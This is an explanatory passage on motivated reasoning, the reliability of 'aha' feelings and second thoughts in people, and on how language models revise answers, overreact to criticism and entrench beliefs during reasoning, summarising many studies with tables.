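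Kelly extends this to scrutiny motivated by a wish. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly looked for flaws in the arguments that nobody has knowledge or free will, because he wanted to conclude that people have both. Any real flaw he found counted as much as it would have if a disappointed sceptic had found it.

A similar imbalance affects explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and stops looking. Someone who doesn't will look for another and may think of one, such as an older population. The difference in murder rates then supports deterrence less than it would have, just as the possibility of condensation weakened the case for Omar's leaking pipe. So each person may be responding correctly to the explanations they have in mind.

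Kelly doubts that dividing one's effort this way is unreasonable. Scientists spend far more time on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and science would probably suffer if they didn't. How long to think about an argument is a practical question and may depend on how much time one has, but how confident to be afterwards depends on the evidence.

One objection is that this makes belief depend on luck. Two people who read the same studies in opposite orders may form opposite first opinions, scrutinize opposite halves of the evidence and end up disagreeing permanently. Kelly replies that they have the same data but different evidence, in a broader sense that includes the possible explanations each has thought of. The order affects what each person should believe only by affecting what she becomes aware of.

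But Kelly accepts that the defence has a limit. Suppose everything you know about a man called Leopold comes from someone who passes on the bad news about him and holds back the good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you find out that your informant has been selective, and then you have to revise your opinion. Similarly, a person who learns that people scrutinize unwelcome evidence harder should become less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from this habit.

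Westfall disagrees with this last step in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, arguing that even people who realize they are in a polarizing situation do not always need to lower their confidence. Others have developed the earlier steps. Kevin Dorst, whose paper on "rational polarization" is the subject of MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?*, also argues that people move apart because they look for flaws in different places. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* goes further and suggests that where misinformation is common, the best protection against it may be to keep to like-minded company.

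Kelly's concession seems right in Leila's case. She knows how much she wants the café, and from the two mistakes she found she can estimate roughly how many she would find on the other side. If she stays at 80%, she is ignoring something she knows. The defence works best for people who have no idea that their evidence is lopsided, which is rarely true of someone deciding whether to buy something she longs for.

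### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the psychological research and concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for one, and because they find real reasons, they keep an "illusion of objectivity". Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She doesn't realize that she could have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

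Arie Kruglanski and colleagues had proposed that everyone follows much the same sequence of thoughts, and that a wish determines when a person stops. Kunda thinks a wish can also directly affect which memories and rules of reasoning a person uses.

It is hard to show that a wish is responsible for a conclusion. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions only because those conclusions fit what they already believed, and the critics could reinterpret every existing study this way. Some of the classic work is now also in doubt. The theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own opinion will change that opinion more than people who had little choice. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses an attempt by many laboratories to repeat this experiment, which did not confirm the prediction.

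More direct evidence comes from *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran their first experiment with 324 Canadian students and then with 700 American ones. Participants read an interview with a fictitious politician, listed three good and three bad things about her, and rated her. Half then learned that she shared their politics, and half that she was on the other side. Everyone rated her again and said what opinion of her they *wished* they had. Finally, they reread their six thoughts, considered how clear and certain each was, and rated her a third time.

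The participants learned nothing new about the politician between the second and third ratings, but their desired opinions predicted how their actual opinions changed, in these two samples and in three other datasets. This is close to a laboratory version of motivated drift, because an observer who knew only the desired opinion could have predicted the direction of the change. But the politician's party is relevant information, and some participants may have needed more time to absorb it. The ratings also measured how much people liked her, and people can like or dislike someone without being wrong about any fact.

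Reflection can make opinions more extreme even when people have no obvious wish to reach a particular conclusion. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, asked 64 students to rate imaginary people, each described with four or eight adjectives, on a 15-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking. For each student, the experimenters then picked four people whom the student had moderately liked or disliked. The student spent 90 seconds either thinking about one of these people or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and then rated the person again.

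After thinking, 52.3% of the ratings were more extreme in their original direction, compared with 39.1% after the distracting questionnaire. The whole difference came from the descriptions with four adjectives, where the average rating became 0.53 points more extreme after thought and moved 0.34 points back towards neutral after distraction. For descriptions with eight adjectives, thought and distraction had the same effect.

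Tesser and Cowan suggest that a short description leaves more room for invention. A student who has read that someone is honest and kind may decide that he is probably generous too, like him more, and forget that nobody said he was generous. But when the students wrote down their thoughts afterwards, those who had been left to think did not list more thoughts that fitted their first impression than those who had been distracted, so the explanation remains uncertain. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) explores whether people's assessments of their own thoughts also play a part. On either explanation, a person with few facts should be wary when her opinion grows stronger the longer she thinks. But the shifts in Tesser and Cowan's experiment were small, and much of the gap between the groups arose because the distracted students' opinions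 weakened.

People cannot reliably detect such influences by asking themselves why they believe something. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, describes a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared stockings laid out in a row. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the knit and the workmanship, and none of them mentioned the position.

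### The feeling of insight

If a person's reasons do not show whether she has had an insight, her experience of it might. On puzzles, the "aha" feeling, in which an answer arrives suddenly and seems certain, is a fairly good sign that the answer is right. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* describes four experiments by Carola Salvi and colleagues, in which people had 15 or 16 seconds to solve each puzzle. One kind of puzzle asked for a word that forms a compound with each of three others, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). After each answer, participants said whether it had come suddenly or they had worked it out step by step.

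In the word puzzles, 94% of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78% of the others. In a set of visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%. Guessing explains part of the gap. Answers given in the last five seconds were much more likely to be wrong, and most of these late errors came from people who said they had been working step by step. People who waited for an "aha" tended to let the time run out rather than guess.

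Later research has found the same pattern with lower accuracy. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 420 people attempted each of three kinds of word puzzle. On puzzles like the one about apples, 63% of sudden answers and 38% of worked-out ones were correct. On the hardest kind, the figures were 38% and 19%, so sudden answers were twice as likely to be right but still usually wrong.

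These puzzles may make the feeling of insight seem more reliable than it is. Someone who thinks of "apple" can quickly check that it fits all three words, so their certainty may come partly from that reliable check. In *Insight with stumpers*, Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) point out that most laboratory puzzles make it hard to separate feeling correct from being correct, so they use riddles with a plausible wrong answer instead.

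The Cognitive Reflection Test also consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. The best known asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Olszewska-Kapusta and Sobków (2026), in *Are Insight Measures Insightful?*, found that people's "aha" ratings on this test, and on a verbal version of it, did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The feeling was stronger on the verbal version than on traditional insight puzzles.

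The feeling is also a poor guide to how someone reached an answer. Psychologists have often taken it as a sign that a person has dropped a mistaken way of seeing the problem. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested this with 377 students and four puzzles that usually mislead people at first. In one, the solver must turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. The "aha" ratings were highest among students whose first move was correct and who therefore had no mistaken view to drop. Wiley and Miller conclude that an "aha" is a judgment people make from several clues, including how easily the answer came and how pleased they are to have it.

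A person may be able to get the feeling of insight from something unrelated to whether an idea is true. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants tried to solve anagrams that looked like words related to ones they had been thinking about. Many had an "aha" about the wrong word, though false insights felt weaker than true ones.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested whether a feeling of insight could make an unrelated claim seem truer. Participants saw claims such as "Free will is a powerful ____" with the last word scrambled ("oinliusl", for "illusion"). They had 15 seconds to unscramble it, then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and said whether they had felt an "aha". The researchers recruited 1,500 Americans, then repeated the experiment with 1,500 more. After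 exclusions, about 440 people in each sample had solved anagrams, and most of the rest had rated the claims without anagrams.

| | Average rating with an "aha" | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 |
| Second sample | 7.34 | 6.52 |

Being good at anagrams has nothing to do with whether free will is an illusion, yet people rated the claims nearly a point truer. These figures alone do not prove that the feeling caused the belief, because someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily and enjoy finding it more.

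A second experiment provides a partial answer. One group solved the anagrams, waited ten seconds, and then saw the claims. Their average rating was 5.98, compared with 6.94 in a group that followed the original procedure. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the feeling has to coincide with the claim. But the group that waited also solved the anagrams without seeing the unfinished claims, so the delay may not be the only cause of the difference.

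Someone like Leila risks letting the pleasure of a real insight affect how she judges whatever else is on her mind. She was right to feel pleased when she remembered that the rent letter was for the shop next door. But the whole plan may seem sounder while that pleasure lasts, even though the feeling isn't evidence about the other nine arguments.

The feeling of insight may mislead people most when nothing can quickly prove them wrong. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, the participants had described their most creative idea, said whether it felt like an "aha", and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

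| Ideas | Rating on the day | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an "aha" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an "aha" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' "aha" ideas lost value. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because problems in physics tend to have one right answer, which the mind can compare with what it already knows, while a story can succeed in many ways. But the two groups also differed in other ways, such as age, with the writers about 15 years older on average. The writers' "aha" ideas still stayed slightly ahead of their other ideas, so the feeling seems to have exaggerated a real difference. In a second, laboratory study, the strength of the feeling on an open-ended task predicted people's own ratings of their ideas far better than it predicted objective ratings.

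### Where second thoughts help

Reflection has its best record on questions, such as those on exams, that have a right answer and let people spot their own mistakes. In *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) studied the eraser marks on 1,561 exam papers from a psychology course and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these changes, 51% were from wrong to right, 25% were from right to wrong, and the rest were from one wrong answer to another. Changing an answer was about twice as likely to help as to hurt, despite the common advice against it.

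The students chose which answers to change, and presumably changed the ones they had come to doubt. The figures do not show that they would have gained by changing answers they were happy with. They also had no reason to want the answer to be B rather than C. They wanted only to get it right, which is very different from Leila's position.

Kunda reviewed many experiments on people who wanted only to be accurate, usually because they expected to have to justify their judgments. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and in one study they were less overconfident. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, having to justify their judgments helped people only if they knew about it before they saw the information. This is discouraging for reflection, which starts after a person has taken in the facts, perhaps carelessly.

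Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help when people don't know a better method. Incentives to be accurate did not correct several common errors, such as people's belief, once they know an outcome, that they could have predicted it. More thought can even make judgments worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger gave people some useful information about a person along with irrelevant details. Those who expected to justify their predictions thought harder about all of it and gave the irrelevant details more weight.

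A little extra reflection seems to change people's judgments about philosophical thought experiments less than philosophers might hope. Some philosophers dismiss surveys of ordinary people's judgments because they think the participants answered without thinking. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues tested this objection by making some participants wait before answering, paying some for correct answers, asking some for their reasons and prompting others to think analytically. Their judgments hardly differed from those of people who answered in the ordinary way. The result does not support the idea that people's quick judgments would move towards those of philosophers if they paused to think. It also does not show that philosophical training changes nothing, because a few minutes in a survey is very little compared with years of study.

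Reflection may also change a person's reasons for a belief without changing the belief. Byrd, in *Is Reflective Reasoning Supposed To Change Your Mind?*, suggests that this is more likely when the person would lose a lot by changing the belief. Someone who multiplies 121 by 17 and gets the wrong answer loses nothing by correcting it. But a pastor of thirty years, who would lose job, friends and pension along with the faith, may come out of an evening of doubt with the same belief and some new arguments for it. Byrd's conjecture fits Kunda's conclusion that people look for justifications.

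Thinking with other people may work better. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has used findings like the one about stockings to argue that reflection is much less reliable than philosophers suppose. Ambardekar replies that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone, and that there is some reason, though not proof, to think reflection is reliable when people disagree and exchange reasons. If Leila discusses the café with a brother who thinks it is a terrible idea, he will start with the five arguments she left unchecked. A friend who hopes to work there would probably leave them unchecked too.

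## When language models revise answers that can be checked

Researchers can use questions with known answers to count how often a second look helps a language model, a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can ask it the same question many times and either show it its first answer or hide it. Hiding the answer is something like making Leila forget her favourite arguments and consider the café afresh, which nobody can do.

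### How an answer changes with no new input

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far, including its own, to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its answer may therefore differ by chance from one attempt to the next.

An answer can also change because the model writes out more reasoning before giving it. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and it works a little like Nadia's multiplications in the birthday problem, since later steps can use earlier ones. Partway through, the model may write something like "Wait" and switch to a different approach. A user may also ask the model to review an answer it has already given, which is called self-critique. In all these cases the model gets no new evidence about the question.

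Researchers should measure the benefit of reasoning before answering separately from the benefit of revising a finished answer, because revision may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The four outcomes of a revision

A revision can keep a right answer, lose a right answer, correct a wrong answer or leave the answer wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts these outcomes for 29 models that anyone can download. The table gives one result from a test of school arithmetic and one from a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

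| Model and test | Right, kept | Right, lost | Wrong, corrected | Wrong, kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 17.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 89.3% | 88.2% |

Only the two middle outcomes change the accuracy:

net gain = (share wrong at first × rate of correcting wrong answers) − (share right at first × rate of losing right answers).

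Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, while the smaller one changed 19.1%. Yet revision raised the smaller model's accuracy and lowered the larger one's, because the larger model began with about eight right answers for every wrong one, so even its low error rate produced more losses than corrections. A model that is right 90% of the time gains from revision only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

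Telling a model to be more critical does not solve this problem. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B three kinds of instruction and averaged the results over three tests.

| Instruction | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question again | 90.9% | 29.3% |
| Be confident in correct answers | 96.2% | 14.6% |
| Look for errors | 67.8% | 48.7% |

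The instructions mostly changed how readily the model gave up an answer. They did not make it better at both tasks at once.

### Early failures and later training

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could improve their reasoning by criticizing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that these gains disappeared when the models had no outside help. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

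Some of the earlier experiments used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as the model was right, so revision could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even someone guessing on a multiple-choice test will score better if she can keep choosing until she is right. In another experiment, the prompt asking for a revision included useful instructions that were missing from the original question. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the original question, the first answers improved and revision made them worse.

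They also compared methods using the same amount of computing. When three copies of a model debated arithmetic problems, producing nine responses per problem, they reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. Much of the apparent benefit of criticism could therefore have come from having more attempts.

Researchers have since trained models to revise their answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that rewards a model for successful revisions. On a set of mathematics problems, the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, while the rate at which it changed right ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The model had mainly learned not to change right answers, and revision now raised its accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

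A critic can also invent faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its developers trained a checker to find errors in proofs and added a second check of whether those errors were real. They then rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. The early failures of self-critique are therefore weak evidence about models trained this way.

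### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied why models revise too little in some situations and too much in others. They asked models questions such as whether a town's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3. Before the model gave its final answer, they either showed it its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They also either gave it no advice or told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had made up.

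Gemma 3 12B, a small model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points higher than it should have been. Seeing its first answer had given it no new information about the town, just as Tom would gain no independent evidence about Earhart's death by finding his own view in his diary.

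The model overreacted to advice that contradicted its answer. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as Bayesian updating would have moved it. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its odds should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, or 63% confidence. A fall 2.6 times as large would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch answers.

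The model even responded to worthless advice. If an adviser is right half the time on questions with two options, its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the model should have ignored it. But when such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

GPT-4o showed both tendencies. Advice is new evidence, so overreacting to it is not pure reflection. But a request to review an answer could have a similar effect if a model treats the request as a hint that the answer is wrong.

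A model may also be more likely to correct a mistake that seems to be someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 models without special training in reasoning. On average, the models failed 64.5% of the time to correct errors in their own work that they did correct when the same errors appeared in the user's text.

A model that recognizes an error may still fail to fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its wrong solutions to arithmetic problems as wrong, but it corrected fewer than a third of them in a single attempt.

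### Changing course partway through

Some models trained to reason at length write "Wait" in the middle of a chain of thought, start again and reach the right answer. People have compared these episodes to the human "aha" experience. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether these restarts help. They collected over a million chains of thought, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models working on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to identify the chains in which the model switched strategy.

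About 6.3% of the chains contained such a shift, and these were usually less accurate. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of the chains with a shift and 33% of those without. Part of this gap arises because hard problems cause both shifts and errors. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared chains on the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. These results give little sign that the shifts were insights, but they do not show that the shifts did harm, since a model may change course because its first attempt is already failing.

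d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro got better results from a second pass, in which they asked the smallest model each question again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. This raised its overall accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger for answers the model was uncertain about, meaning that it had spread probability over many possible next tokens.

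Across 320,000 pairs of answers, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong, a ratio of about two to one, much like that of the students who changed their exam answers. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and lost about 23% of its right ones, so it gained because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would fall to about 66%. A stronger model would probably have different rates, so this result does not show whether reconsidering would help it.

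### Finding a better answer and dropping it

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, studied how larger and more recent models revise their answers within a chain of thought. They used 400 rebus puzzles, in which a picture stands for a word or phrase. In one, the letters M and A sit inside a large E, and the answer is "Maine" ("M, A in E"). For each of eleven models, they compared the first answer the model favoured in its reasoning with its final answer, wherever the text showed both.

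All eleven models were more accurate after revising their answers, by between 0.6 and 11.4 percentage points, although several of the gains were small enough to be chance. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong answers and abandoned 6 of its 101 right ones. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of its 203 wrong answers and abandoned 4 of its 94 right ones. Of the 68 puzzles that both models got wrong at first, Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 4 and Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 10, which left Qwen 3.8 Max with 58 still wrong.

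Many revisions started well but failed. A conflict between the answer and the clues came up in 78% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's chains of thought, but fewer than half of those led to an effective revision. Doubao 2.1 Pro found a better interpretation 1,084 times but failed to keep it 653 times.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the earlier reasoning was hindering the models. When a model had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict, they deleted its earlier reasoning but left the puzzle and a note of the conflict.

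| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Left in | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Deleted | 25% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Left in | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Deleted | 9% | 16% |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models gave up wrong answers far more often, but they usually replaced them with other wrong answers. They also made more mistakes on puzzles they had been getting right.

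GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were tested with extended reasoning switched off, so these results do not show what the strongest models can do.

### Revision in stronger models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that revision works best when a model can easily check its answer. One of their tasks was to make a long logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Solutions to this task are hard to find but straightforward to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on it from 76% to 94%, without changing any correct answers to incorrect ones.

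Google's Gemini Pro models started out stronger and gained less. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all questions. The first three rows are for Gemini 3 Pro and the last is for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Wrong, corrected | Right, lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Difficult reasoning, open answers | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Difficult reasoning, multiple choice | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
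| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 10.6 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

The last two gains could be due to chance. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less partly because they may already correct themselves while reasoning.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, gave thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, problems closer to real research. Each model had to choose the best of several designs for a computer system, and could consult a flawed simulator that recommended one of them. The flaw made the recommendation wrong in only half of the problems, so a model could not succeed just by noticing the flaw.

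The researchers then asked each model to review its choice, without giving it new evidence or telling it whether it was right. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. The strongest models benefited mainly by returning to sound recommendations they had first rejected. In the same request, the researchers also asked the models to name any flaw that mattered, and the models could open files they had skipped. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a more helpful question or from more reading.

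Revision can make answers worse, so it would be useful to know when to ask for it. A model's stated confidence may not be the best guide. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The probabilities the model gives to possible answers are more closely related to whether it is right.

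Zhang trained programs to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. On the reading test, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only selected answers raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of reasoning about causes, another model improved from 56.1% to 83.7% by revising every answer and gained nothing from revising selectively. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead has a model revise several separate attempts and then take a vote, so that if revision spoils only one attempt, the others can outvote it.

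### Reasoning longer before answering

Reasoning before answering can help even a model that is unreliable at revising its answers. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same task, classifying objects in telescope images as, for example, asteroids or supernovae. Reasoning first raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 48.9% to 60.6% and GPT-5.4's from 43.7% to 51.1%. The researchers also let each model retry images it had been unsure about. Claude Opus 4.7 improved with no visible losses, but GPT-5.4 lost 18.75% of the answers it had got right.

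More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, models read about an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest.

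In another version, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often treated this as the famous birthday problem and began a complicated, unnecessary calculation.

The harm from longer reasoning depended on the task and the model. Accuracy did not fall on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 was more stable than the other two models on the fruit question. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

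In one task that more closely resembles everyday judgment, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as how long they studied and slept. Study time was the best predictor. Claude Opus 4 relied on it heavily when it answered at once, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, and its predictions got worse. Sleep and stress are plausible reasons for a poor grade, and reasoning alone could not show how little they mattered among these students. When Gema and colleagues included the real grades of 8 or 16 other students in the prompt, the model kept relying mainly on study time however long it reasoned.

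## When a model's opinions move and no answer key exists

Nobody can yet score a language model's revised forecast about next year's election, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to score its revised view on the ethics of eating meat. Researchers can still check whether the direction of the change was predictable. By the martingale property, a model's initial credence should not predict whether that credence will rise or fall on average.

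He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They recorded a model's credences on many questions before and after a stretch of reasoning, and fitted a straight line to the results:

change in credence = intercept + slope × initial credence.

The slope is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a thinker with the martingale property. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and the intercept is −0.05. Then, on average, a credence of 0.8 rises to 0.83, a credence of 0.2 falls to 0.17, and a credence of 0.5 stays the same. Reasoning has strengthened the model's initial leaning, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope would mean reasoning tends to weaken that leaning.

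The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on forecasts, value questions and paper reviews. The forecasts concerned events that happened after the models' training data ended. The value questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the paper reviews, the model read a summary and reviews of a research paper and decided whether a conference should accept it. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, assigned a credence to each step of the reasoning.

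The researchers tested every model with no special instruction, with an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, and with an instruction to give only arguments for its existing view. The table averages the slopes of the six models when they used a chain of thought.

| Questions | No special instruction | "You may be wrong" | "Argue only for your view" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
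| Value questions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper reviews | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

Of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction, 51 had a positive slope. The three negative slopes all came from models reviewing papers when told to argue only for their own view. He and colleagues meant that instruction to produce entrenchment, so this result is odd. They report average slopes of 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for value questions, but the average for paper reviews ignores the minus signs and is 0.057 when they are included.

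These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so their effects can add up. If credences move away from 0.5, ten steps at the average slope for forecasting questions would take a credence of 0.6 to about 0.64, and ten steps at the average slope for value questions would take it to about 0.77.

On the forecasting questions, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. With a chain of thought, a slope near zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. At a slope of about 0.04, the score was worse than 0.25. He et al. could not show the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because conference decisions are erratic. Value questions have no outcomes to compare with. Even so, reasoning moved credences slightly closer to the truth on average, so a positive slope does not mean the first answers were better.

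### A timid guess or a biased judge?

A positive slope could come from a flawed first guess rather than flawed reasoning. Suppose a forecaster always starts too close to 0.5. She says 0.74 when her evidence supports 0.8, and 0.26 when it supports 0.2. After thinking it over, she moves to 0.8 or 0.2. Her slope is 0.25, even though her reasoning only corrected her first guess.

Language models' forecasts often seem too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system whose Brier scores improved when its developers pushed its forecasts towards 0 and 1. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave events that happened lower probabilities than betting markets did. Llama 4 Scout, one of the models He and colleagues tested, gave cautious forecasts even when the market was nearly certain. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since a lower probability always looks like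 a mistake once the event has happened.

Overly cautious first guesses cannot explain the worst results, though. If forecasts do worse than answering 50% every time, the best uniform correction is to move them more than halfway back to 0.5. At a slope of 0.04, a credence takes about 18 steps to double its distance from 0.5. So unless the reasoning was longer than that, those models' first guesses were already too far from 0.5, and reasoning moved them farther away.

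The judge, GPT-4o, is a more serious worry. It was instructed to give its own opinion of each question, as an independent observer, and its starting credence was its opinion before reading any of the reasoning. The slope therefore measures how the reasoning moves a reader, and a one-sided essay can make its reader steadily more confident even if its writer's confidence never changes. Two people who did the same task mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but each covered only about 20 questions.

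The judge also saw the whole chain of thought at once. He et al. told it to base each credence only on the steps up to that point, but it may not have been able to ignore the ending. Suppose a reasoner starts at 0.7 or 0.3 and is equally likely to move up or down by 0.1, so there is no entrenchment. If the judge, having seen the ending, records a starting credence one fifth of the way towards it, higher recorded starts will tend to go with upward moves, and the reasoner will appear slightly entrenched.

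| True start | End | Start the judge records | Change the judge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The true slope is zero, but the judge's figures give a slope of 0.04, about the same as the average for forecasts. Showing the judge one step at a time would rule out this error. Agreement among judges does not, because they could all see the ending.

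Like Augenblick and Rabin's rule, the score can miss motivated drift. If Leila's credence in a welcome conclusion rose by 0.1 whatever its starting value, her slope would be zero, and the 0.1 would show up only in the intercept.

DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it was much less prone to entrenchment. Its slopes on value questions averaged 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the other five, and its changes of mind more often moved it towards the truth. He et al. say they have not studied such models systematically. Developers now train most leading models this way, so results from the other five may not apply well to current systems.

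Longer reasoning can improve a newer model's forecasts, depending on the method the model uses. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 90 questions from a betting market. Limiting it to brief reasoning made its forecasts markedly worse when it simply reasoned and searched the web, but did much less harm when it followed a structured procedure for breaking each question down. Because the model could search the web, some of the benefit of longer reasoning may have come from what it looked up.

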